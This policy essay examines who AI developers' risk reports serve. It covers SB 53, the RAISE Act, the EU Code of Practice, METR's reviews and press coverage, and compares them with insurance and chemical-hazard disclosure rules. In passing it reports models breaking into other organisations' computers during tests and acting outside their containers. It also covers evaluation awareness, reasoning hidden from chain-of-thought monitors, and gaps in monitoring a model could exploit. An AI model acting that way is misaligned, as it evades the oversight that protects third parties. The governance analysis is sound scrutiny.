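*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces the main frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU partly to developers' own frameworks. This helps explain why the laws call for similar documents.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it, and summarizes their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger public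 safety or security.

SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than Anthropic's. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes, in certain ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. One of those ways is carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so a cyberattack on a hospital could qualify if it killed or seriously injured enough people.

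SB 53 requires a developer's transparency report to include a way for people to contact the developer, and it lets members of the public report a serious safety incident to the state. But only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A patient who thinks a developer has broken its own framework can complain but cannot sue the company under the law.

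Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

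A new office for frontier AI inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers, will publish a report every year from 2028. These reports would give the public an account from a body that doesn't sell AI models, and the office could write them for people who have never read a system card.

The office will have much less power over AI developers than the department has over insurers. The department can take control of a failing insurer through the courts, but the main sanction in the RAISE Act is a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. So the office may inform the public well but be unable to act on its behalf as an insurance supervisor does for policyholders.

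Congress could still override both states. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have displaced much state law.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

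A company that follows the code sends the Commission's AI Office a full report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In the report, the company has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, with enough detail for officials to understand the reasoning. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

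The public gets less, because the company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only if, and to the extent that, they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable one already assessed. An insurer, by contrast, must publish a report every year, whether or not anyone thinks it necessary.

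### The intended readers compared

The table includes the new summary for insurance policyholders as a benchmark.

| Document | Named addressee | Assumed expertise | Public? | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, public version | Nobody in particular | AI safety research | Yes, with redactions | Check the argument and criticise it |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, full version | At least 200 employees, the board and the trust | AI safety research | No | Object inside the company; the trust can ask for outside review |
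| System cards and model cards | Nobody in particular | Machine learning | Yes | Compare models, choose one or build extra safeguards |
| SB 53 framework and transparency report | The public | Little for the basic facts, a lot for the risk summaries | Yes, with redactions | Contact the developer; compare its promises with its conduct |
| SB 53 summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Technical advice available to officials | No | Ask questions or alert other authorities |
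| RAISE Act incident report | The new office in New York | Technical advice available to officials | Not when filed | Respond to the incident; the state can seek fines for breaches |
| RAISE Act annual report, from 2028 | The public | Not yet known | Yes | Press legislators or developers for changes |
| EU model report | AI Office | High | No | Demand information or safeguards; the Commission can impose fines |
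| EU public summary | The public | Varies by company | Only under conditions | Learn the main findings and safeguards |
| Insurer's policyholder summary, for comparison | Policyholders and beneficiaries | None | Yes | Choose, question or sometimes leave an insurer |

Only the insurance summary is addressed specifically to the people who would bear the loss.

### Risk from internal use

A model can harm outsiders before its developer has sold it to anyone. It might break into another organisation's computers during a test, and Anthropic's own tests have already led to such break-ins. It might also let criminals steal it, or tamper with the training of a later model that millions of people will use.

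Internal use may become a larger part of the problem. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in releases protects people from misuse by customers, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using its newest models internally. It also means fewer reports. A California transparency report is due when a model is released, and an EU model report is due when it goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never need either.

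Under SB 53, the public can read how a developer says it manages the risk from internal use, but not what its assessments of that risk found. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on access to public records, and the legislature reasoned that these assessments, like reports of serious incidents, could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The EU code protects safeguards and commercial secrets for similar reasons.

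Companies have good reasons to withhold details from public risk reports. A list of the activities that a company's monitors don't check would help a thief or a dishonest employee. Companies may also be franker with officials if competitors and opposing lawyers can't read what they write. Insurance supervisors rely on confidential reports too.

But these reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. Anthropic told the public that Model 2 exists, that staff use it heavily and that it is somewhat more capable than the company's best released model. It also published its rating of the misalignment risk. None of this would be much use to an attacker. California could have required a redacted public summary of this kind, as it does for released models. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on serious incidents that anonymizes and combines the companies' details,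 but the law doesn't require such a report on risks from internal use.

Confidential reporting also works better when the official who reads the report can act on it. An insurance supervisor can intervene when an insurer weakens. The Office of Emergency Services can pass information to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to stop using a model.

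Elected politicians can try to fill the gap. After Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents in July, Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, sent the company a list of questions. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called its answers insufficient. He complained in particular that the company had not addressed how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised container, the closed-off environment where it is supposed to stay. His constituents might reasonably want that number, but a single member of Congress can't force a company to provide it.

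### Should the reports be for experts?

One view is that risk reports should be written for experts, because almost nobody exposed to the risk can check whether a model hid its abilities during a test. Experts can use the details to challenge a company's reasoning. In its August report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring skips steps in which a model doesn't use outside tools, on the theory that such steps can't do damage. Mowshowitz objected that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade the person it is working with, and that no activity should be fully exempt from monitoring. A five-page summary would probably have left out that disclosure. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, but changed his mind because they revealed so much that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming.

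A simple summary could also mislead people if experts haven't properly checked the assessment behind it. The solvency ratio in an insurer's summary follows common rules and is usually audited by an outside firm, whereas an AI developer that calls a risk "low" is judging itself on its own scale. People who read only that word may be reassured without having learned anything.

The opposing view is that people exposed to a danger are owed an account of it, whether or not they can check the technical argument. One reason is that a safety researcher can say whether Anthropic has estimated the risk correctly, but has no special authority to decide whether other people should have to live with it. Anthropic made that judgment itself in February, when it concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test adds up gains and losses across society, so a company can pass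 it even if the gains go to its customers and shareholders and the losses fall on hospital patients. Voters and legislators may think that unfair, but they need to know about the judgment before they can object to it.

Experts are therefore the right readers for the evidence, but the conclusion and the reasons for accepting the risk should also be written for other readers. The patient has a strong claim to be told, in words she can follow, what could happen to her, how likely the developer thinks it is, and why the developer is going ahead anyway.

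Anthropic accepts a similar obligation elsewhere. In the foreword to its 2026 Public Benefit Report, company president Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work" (Anthropic (2026)). The report has fewer than twenty pages before the appendix, and the foreword is in plain language. It describes new proteins that could lead to medicines, help for teams fighting Ebola, and software flaws found before attackers could exploit them. The chapter on the technical problems of AI safety is three pages long. A patient can easily learn from this report how Anthropic's models might help her, but for a full account of how they might endanger her, she has to read the 186 pages written for safety researchers.

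## How independent reviewers and the press carry reports to the public

The patient does not have to read those 186 pages if somebody she trusts reads them and tells her what they mean. Most people who worry about an insurer's finances rely on an intermediary who reads the technical reports and passes on a judgment.

### Who pays the intermediaries

Insurers usually pay the rating agencies that grade them, such as A.M. Best, because an insurer without a grade would lose business. Brokers, who help customers choose policies, often avoid insurers below a certain grade. Their income is mostly commission, which the insurer pays out of the premium. Analysts at banks and investment funds study insurers in more detail, and investors pay for their work through fees.

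Suppose a bakery pays €4,000 a year for insurance and its broker receives 15% of that. The owner pays €600 for the broker's advice without seeing a separate bill, and a little of the remaining €3,400 helps pay for the insurer's rating. She may never have heard of a Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR), but her premiums and those of other customers help pay people to check insurers.

An agency that depends on insurers' fees may be tempted to grade them generously. In *When Insurers Exit*, the economists Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva found that a newer agency, Demotech, gave good grades to fragile home insurers in Florida. Many of these insurers would have fallen below mortgage lenders' minimum standards under an older agency's methods. Customers limit this problem somewhat, because they will leave a broker if they can't collect on their claims.

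People who buy nothing from an AI developer pay no premium that could fund a reviewer. If a thorough review cost $3 million and helped protect 300 million people, it would cost one cent per person. But nobody could collect that cent, because people who refused to pay would get the same protection.

Somebody else therefore has to pay. Developers can afford it, but then the reviewer depends on the company it judges and has no income from bystanders to offset that influence. Donors have no such conflict, but they may lose interest. Taxpayers are a better match for the affected public, and they already fund the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from several developers. However, British taxpayers may not want to pay for reviews that protect people in other countries. Governments could also charge developers a levy and let a public body choose the reviewers, as many countries charge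 financial firms for their own supervision.

The most prominent outside reviewer of Anthropic's reports is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that accepts donations.

### METR's reviews from October 2025 to May 2026

Before Anthropic had a regular Risk Report, it wrote a pilot report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, and concluded that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed about ten weeks of work. During that time METR received much that the public did not see, including the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic also answered a list of questions about assumptions the report's argument depended on.

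Anthropic relied partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to find signs of bad intentions. Training that rewards or penalises this reasoning could teach a model to leave those signs out. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, a correction that no reader of the public version could have prompted.

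An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier ones. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned harmful behaviour that it could carry out without writing down its reasoning. METR also thought Anthropic had underestimated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which could lead it to behave better than usual. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the models' abilities were limited. It also judged the redactions reasonable, which required access to both the redacted and unredacted versions.

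In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The dispute again centred on evaluation awareness. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This reassurance is uncomfortable for the patient, because some of the evidence that the model was safe came from exposing people like her to it.

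Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR published a review of each version. METR recommended that readers read its review of the original, which describes the problems METR found before Anthropic could fix them.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had claimed in its February Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

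METR thought the survey had too few respondents and offered them answers that were too coarse. METR had found in earlier research that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of the work.

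METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, but it repeated its criticism in an updated review that took the planned changes into account.

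A newspaper could accurately summarise that review as either "Reviewer agrees risk is very low" or "Reviewer finds Anthropic's case inadequate". Most people would want to know how high the risk is, but a legislator deciding whether developers can be trusted to assess themselves would learn more from the second headline.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports can't show whether other companies are more careful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. It was a pilot assessment of AI agents that the companies used internally between mid-February and mid-March. It focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission or control.

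California keeps developers' own summaries of risk from internal use out of public view, so an outside account of that risk is especially valuable. METR also told readers that, except where noted, it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. But the companies took part voluntarily, so an AI developer that stays out of a pilot doesn't appear in the results, whereas every EU insurer has to publish its solvency figures.

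### When Anthropic must get an outside review

Anthropic must get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a significantly redacted report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if the company concludes either that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, but this makes a review compulsory only if Anthropic also decides that its model has crossed the threshold. The company therefore has considerable control over when it must let others check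 its judgment.

The rules on who can review are stricter. Anthropic proposes the reviewers and consults its board, but since April 2026 it has also needed the trust's approval. Reviewers must be experts who would lose something by being too lenient. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't be related to Anthropic's staff, live with them or be in a relationship with them. Like a listed company whose audit committee chooses the auditor, Anthropic keeps the choice away from management but within the company.

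In a compulsory review, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

### What the press made of the August report

Far more people will read a news story about a risk report than METR's assessment of it. Axios, The Next Web and SiliconANGLE (*Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026) all covered Anthropic's August Risk Report. The table compares their articles with five of the report's main points.

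| Point in Anthropic's report | Axios | SiliconANGLE | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating for misalignment rises from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests | Kept | Distorted: gives the ratings but calls this a smaller hazard | Kept |
| Anthropic's arguments probably still support "very low" | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Filters against biological weapons did not cover some contractors, so February's rating was too low | Lost | Lost | Kept, as the main story |
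| AI has not doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic is less sure of this than before | Partly kept: quotes the doubt but not what it is about | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Staff use Model 2 heavily, and Anthropic has no plans to release it | Kept | Partly kept: omits the release plans | Partly kept: omits how heavily staff use it |

The loss in the third row matters most to people outside the company, since a biological weapon could kill people who have never used AI. The Next Web reported that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people, who had 133 million exchanges with the models. The same fault switched off the records that would have let Anthropic notice. The company later searched the conversations with another model. Staff set aside deliberate safety tests, read the most worrying of the remaining conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

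The article includes all of this, but its headline mentions only the 133 million chats and the missing filters. Someone who read only the headline would be more alarmed than someone who read the whole article. Most readers of the other two articles would not know there had been a problem.

Mistakes also spread from one article to another. SiliconANGLE wrote that in June Anthropic had disclosed three cyberattacks by its models. The company disclosed them on 30 July, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. Three days after SiliconANGLE's article, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated both the wrong date and the claim about smaller hazards, citing only SiliconANGLE. A reader who compared the two articles would have found that they agreed on both points.

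An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) attributed Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 to increased concern about risk. But the company had told Axios only that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz thinks danger is one of several plausible reasons, so the summary may be right, but it presents a guess as a fact.

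A few articles about one report aren't enough to judge how accurate the press usually is. But the journalist who wrote the best account had to read well past the executive summary, and busy outlets will probably copy whatever a developer puts at the front of a report.

### Reviews that arrive after the news

None of these journalists could quote an outside review of the August report because none had been published yet. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 67 days after the report, and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after the report.

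The delay affected what the public learned. In August, SiliconANGLE and The Next Web reported Anthropic's judgment that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Its verdict covered the models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. A rating agency can also be late, but customers can still leave an insurer after the agency downgrades it.

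Independent commentators are often quicker because they work from the public version and need nobody's permission, but they can't see what is missing. Mowshowitz found several of Anthropic's arguments about its training methods hard to evaluate from outside. He thought better of the company after reading the report, but only assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst.

### Reviewers need the developer's permission

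METR can see some of what is missing, but only because developers let it, and on terms that have varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. For the November review, METR had extensive private data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed material.

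A developer's power to block reviews can mislead the public even if the developer never uses it, because readers who see only favourable reviews can't tell whether it blocked others. The developer can also choose a gentler reviewer next time. Rating agencies are in a stronger position because they can grade an uncooperative insurer from the accounts it has to publish.

This dependence does not seem to have silenced METR. It published the finding that Anthropic's case was inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it more access. But one good relationship is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer had more to hide or a verdict threatened a profitable release.

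Preparing records for outside reviewers can also help a company find incidents before the reviewers read anything. In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts of cybersecurity tests to share with METR, it found a set that its own search had missed. The set included a fourth case in which a model had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases as serious.

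Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft section on misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which the company published and called fair. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. A model reviewing an assessment of itself and similar models is hardly independent, but an outside reviewer, or the trust, can follow up by asking about that redaction.

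### Verdicts for specialists

Even a prompt and independent review would not help the patient much if she couldn't understand it. METR summarises its conclusions clearly, but they concern matters such as the sensitivity of an alignment assessment. METR also gives no simple grade that a hospital or a legislator could use without studying the argument.

An insurer's grade is useful partly because other people act on it. A broker can refuse to recommend an insurer rated below A−, which makes the customer safer even if she doesn't know what the grade means. Nothing comparable happens to a developer if METR finds its evidence inadequate. Giving developers letter grades would not change that by itself, and it could suggest more precision than anyone has about catastrophes that have never happened.

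There is still a good case for writing for specialists. Insurance customers respond to ratings, although few of them seem to read solvency reports. Research on corruption also supports this approach. Lindstedt and Naurin (2010), in *Transparency Is Not Enough*, compared countries and found that making government information available did little to reduce corruption where education, newspaper readership and free elections were weak. They also found that openness controlled by the government worked less well than scrutiny by outsiders such as a free press. Comparisons between countries can't fully separate these causes, and findings about governments may not apply to AI companies. But a Risk Report is also disclosure controlled by the organisation it describes, which is a reason to fund the people who check it and give them legal rights.

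Developers still have reason to publish their reports rather than give them only to specialists. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared Wisconsin hospitals whose safety results were made public with others that received their results privately or not at all. The hospitals with public results did more to improve, particularly where they had scored badly. A follow-up found that they had not lost patients to competitors, so managers seem to have been protecting their reputation rather than their sales. The result is less certain because the public group came from one region and was not chosen at random. Still, the managers who got private reports could understand them just as well but did less to improve. A developer may likewise take METR's criticism more seriously because voters and journalists can see it, even if few of them read to the end.

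## Risk information for people who live near industrial hazards

A family living beside a chemical plant is in much the same position as the hospital patient. They may not buy from the company or own its shares, but an accident at the plant could kill them. Since the 1980s, European and American legislators have required companies or public authorities to tell such neighbours about the danger. AI developers can learn from these rules as well as from insurance, because legislators wrote them for third parties from the start.

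### What people near a European chemical site can find out

In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso spread toxic dioxin over the surrounding area. The EU's rules on major industrial accidents are named after the town. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), or Seveso III, applies to places that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, such as refineries, chemical plants and big fuel depots. These sites are classed as lower-tier or upper-tier. Upper-tier sites face stricter rules because the type and amount of substances they hold pose a higher risk, according to safe.brussels' *Seveso risk*.

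Member states must keep seven items of information about every site permanently available to the public, including online:

1. The operator's name and the site's address.
2. Confirmation that the safety rules apply to the site and that the operator has sent the authorities the required notification or safety report.
3. What the site does, in simple terms.
4. Which substances could cause a major accident, and their main dangers in simple terms.
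5. How people will get a warning and what they should do in an accident, or where to find those instructions online.
6. When inspectors last visited, or where to find the date, and where to ask for details of the inspection.
7. Where to learn more.

For upper-tier sites there are four more:

8. What could happen: the main types of accident, their possible effects on health and the environment, and the measures to control them.
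9. Confirmation that the operator has to prepare for accidents on site and work with the emergency services.
10. Advice from the emergency plan for the surrounding area, including to follow the emergency services' instructions.
11. Whether an accident could affect a neighbouring country, if the site is close to a border.

People near a lower-tier site have to look for the information themselves. For upper-tier sites, the European Union requires member states to make sure that everyone likely to be affected by a major accident receives it without asking, in clear language, at least every five years. Schools, hospitals and other public buildings must receive it too, so a hospital near a large ammonia tank gets a description of the danger. An AI developer has no similar duty to inform a hospital that someone could use its model to help carry out a cyberattack on the hospital.

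Anyone who wants more can request an upper-tier site's full safety report and its list of dangerous substances. If the report contains confidential material, the public can get an edited version, such as a non-technical summary. The new insurance report is similarly divided into a short part for policyholders and a long part for specialists. Unlike policyholders, people who live near a chemical plant don't need a contract with the company to receive the short text.

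The short text leaves out some things that residents might want to know. It gives the date of the last inspection but not the result, and it doesn't have to include the chance of an accident. That chance hardly matters to someone who hears a siren, because she should do the same thing whether the accident was a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million event. It matters much more to someone deciding whether to buy a house nearby or oppose the plant's expansion.

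### Who writes the information and who receives it

*Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024) describes how inspectors from 25 countries apply these rules. In 14 of the countries, operators publish the information themselves, sometimes together with an authority. In the other 11, authorities publish it, using information from the operators. Technical experts usually write the text, and Struckl and Wood doubt that the public understands it.

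One of several stated purposes of this information is to reassure the community that the operator understands the risks and manages them properly. That aim is reasonable if the operator does so, but an operator that doesn't has the same motive to reassure people. AI developers who write their own risk reports have this motive too.

An authority or operator decides who should receive the information by choosing an accident scenario and working out how far the harm could spread. Most countries rely on the operator's analysis, and they commonly use the worst plausible accident rather than the worst imaginable one. A more extreme scenario enlarges the area covered, so more people get a leaflet about a danger that is less likely to reach them.

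In the French city of Rouen, the largest danger zone surrounds a fertiliser plant with a 500-tonne sphere of ammonia. If the sphere suddenly burst, the gas could cause irreversible harm up to 8 kilometres away, according to Daudé and Grancher (2022), in *Culture(s) du risque industriel dans la Métropole Rouen Normandie*. A circle of that radius covers about 200 square kilometres. The authorities have many people to inform in that area, but they can find out where those people live.

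### Do residents read and remember it?

Nearly all the countries told Struckl and Wood that they don't actively check whether people have read and understood the information. The directive doesn't require them to. Researchers have checked in a few places, with mostly discouraging results.

*Major Accident Prevention Risk Communication Effectiveness* (Řeháček, Dlabka et al., 2014) reports a 2013 survey of 1,067 Czech residents of the emergency zones around upper-tier sites. When interviewers showed them the leaflet for their own area, 16% said they had seen it before, and 78% didn't know or couldn't remember. This was before member states had to apply Seveso III, but Czech authorities already had to update the leaflets at least every five years.

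French residents did somewhat better after a 2018 campaign that covered 2.7 million people around 122 sites. *Principaux enseignements de la campagne d'information des populations sur les risques majeurs* (Charpin, Thievent and Bréjassou, 2020) reports on a telephone survey of 2,300 of them the following June. Barely 40% remembered receiving the brochure, and 31% had read it. Delivery had failed in some towns that hired private contractors, and each household got only one copy, which some members may never have seen.

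The instructions were easier to remember, at least in France. Nearly 70% of respondents named the most important one, to take shelter in a building, without prompting. Since far fewer had read the brochure, many must have learned it elsewhere or guessed it. The region had run such campaigns every five years for more than two decades, and in 2018 it also sent out a fridge magnet with the instructions. Charpin and colleagues think the repetition and the magnet helped. They work for the organisations behind the campaign and had no comparison group, but their explanation is plausible. A Belgian leaflet, *Alerte Seveso ?*, opens with an equally short instruction to go indoors, wherever you are.

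Two thirds of the Czech respondents believed they knew how to respond to an accident, but only 14% of the whole sample gave the right response to every hazard they faced. Many would have run away, although the official advice was usually to shelter first. Řeháček and colleagues acknowledge that running away might sometimes be sensible, so their scoring may have been a little too strict.

People who know an instruction may not follow it. About a quarter of the French respondents had trouble accepting that they should leave their children at school during an alert. More than 30% said they would disobey the instruction not to telephone.

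People also forget what they are told. A Dutch study tested a mailing containing a letter from the mayor and the plant's director and a card with emergency instructions. Before the mailing, 17% of residents knew what the siren meant. Afterwards 76% did, but six months later only 44% did. *Communication about environmental health risks* (Fitzpatrick-Lewis, Yost and colleagues, 2010) reviews 24 studies, including this one, and rates them all as weak. The six-month result also comes from only 73 people. Still, if people forget anything like that fast, five years may be too long to wait between leaflets.

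Leaflets sent to homes can also miss people who are in the danger zone only during the day. In a 2018 survey in Rouen, 56% of residents knew the safety instructions, compared with 35% of commuters, who made up more than half of the sample. The following year a large fire broke out at the city's Lubrizol chemical plant and a neighbouring warehouse.

Still, 65% of respondents in the Czech survey wanted to know more about industrial accidents, and the leaflet was their second choice of source after the internet. They particularly wanted to know which sites were dangerous, what could happen and exactly what to do. Only about one in four or five of the people approached took part, though, and those who did may have been more interested than their neighbours.

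### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a highly toxic gas that killed thousands of people in the surrounding neighbourhoods. Americans wanted to know what the factories near them were handling, and Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

Each year, companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The law doesn't require companies to release less, and their reports don't cover how toxic each chemical is or what it might do to people's health. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* (Brett, 2024) cites an EPA estimate from 2002 that each report took a company about 20 hours of work and cost about $1,100.

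The early results looked excellent. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999 while the economy grew, according to Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?*. Investors also seemed to notice the figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value, relative to what would normally be expected, on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the data. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

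A fall in share prices reduces pollution only if companies respond to it. According to Brett, Konar and Cohen found in 1997 that companies whose shares had fallen furthest later made larger cuts in their reported emissions. So the whole action cycle seemed to work, although the readers who started it were investors rather than neighbours.

Reported emissions can fall much more than actual emissions. Suppose a factory uses 11,000 pounds of a solvent a year and releases 10% of it. If the reporting threshold is 10,000 pounds, the factory reports a release of 1,100 pounds. If it then cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it releases 990 pounds but no longer has to report anything, so its reported emissions fall by 100% when its actual emissions have fallen by only 10%.

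Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of Massachusetts's apparent decline in toxic releases may have come from factories that no longer had to report. If the same share applied nationally, the 46% fall would shrink to about 28%. The reporting thresholds also distorted comparisons between factories: when Bennear sorted them into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45% of the rankings could be wrong.

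Companies could also reduce the pollution they reported on site by passing it to someone else. Brett reviews later studies and concludes that the TRI hasn't led to meaningful reductions. Bennear's figures alone don't support a conclusion that strong, because they leave most of the Massachusetts decline unexplained, though other pollution laws could account for some of it. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when states published the raw data for local factories, the pounds released fell but the risk to health hardly changed.

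Few residents seem to have used the inventory directly. In one survey that Fitzpatrick-Lewis and colleagues review, researchers interviewed 974 people in two American counties after the EPA had published a new year of data. Only 2% could name the programme without prompting. Some of the others may have read about a local factory's pollution in a newspaper without knowing where the reporter got the figures. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions.

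House prices also suggest that the information reached some people. According to the economist Nicholas Sanders, prices in affected areas fell by 2 to 3% when new industries had to report to the inventory, a loss of $6,000 to $9,000 on a $300,000 house. Buyers benefited from the warning, but existing owners lost money even though they hadn't caused the pollution, and they could move away from the danger only by selling at the lower price.

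Disclosure can also change a company's behaviour even when the public largely ignores it. American water suppliers must send their customers a yearly water quality report. The EPA found that the public considered these reports confusing and alarming, yet Brett cites a study in which violations of quality standards fell by as much as 40%. She suggests that suppliers feared complaints or monitored their water more carefully because they had to write about it. She also argues that disclosure works best when backed by legal pressure. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. Shoppers mostly ignore the warnings, but companies have changed their products, partly to avoid being sued.

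### Risk Management Plans and reading rooms

The TRI covers pollution that has already happened. After Bhopal and several large American accidents in the late 1980s, Congress also wanted the most dangerous facilities to plan for future accidents. Each of these facilities must submit a Risk Management Plan that describes how it prevents accidents and how it would respond to one. According to the EPA, the plan must also analyse how a worst-case release and a more likely one could affect people and the environment nearby.

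Congress intended the risk management plans to be public. But by the late 1990s the EPA could put them all online, and security officials worried that terrorists would search them for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. In August 1999 a law restricted access to the accident scenarios. EPA and DOJ's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) sets out the rules that followed.

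Residents can still read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms. There are 55 of these, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*. Visitors may take notes but not make photocopies, and each month they can see the scenarios for up to ten facilities located anywhere in the country (EPA, *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*). People can also check online, by telephone or by post whether a particular address might be in a danger zone.

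This is an unusual compromise between publishing information and keeping it secret. About 12,000 facilities have to submit plans, so at ten a month one person would need a century to read them all. That makes it very hard to search the whole country for targets but barely inconveniences a resident who wants to know about the two or three plants near her home. It most hinders researchers and journalists who want to compare plants, and residents depend on them to learn which plants are unusually dangerous.

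The government doesn't appear to publish visitor numbers for the reading rooms. There are 55 rooms for about 340 million people, an average of more than six million people per room. To see the plans, a resident has to know they exist, find the nearest room, arrange a visit and travel there. Probably few people do all that, since few can even name the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which anyone can search from home.

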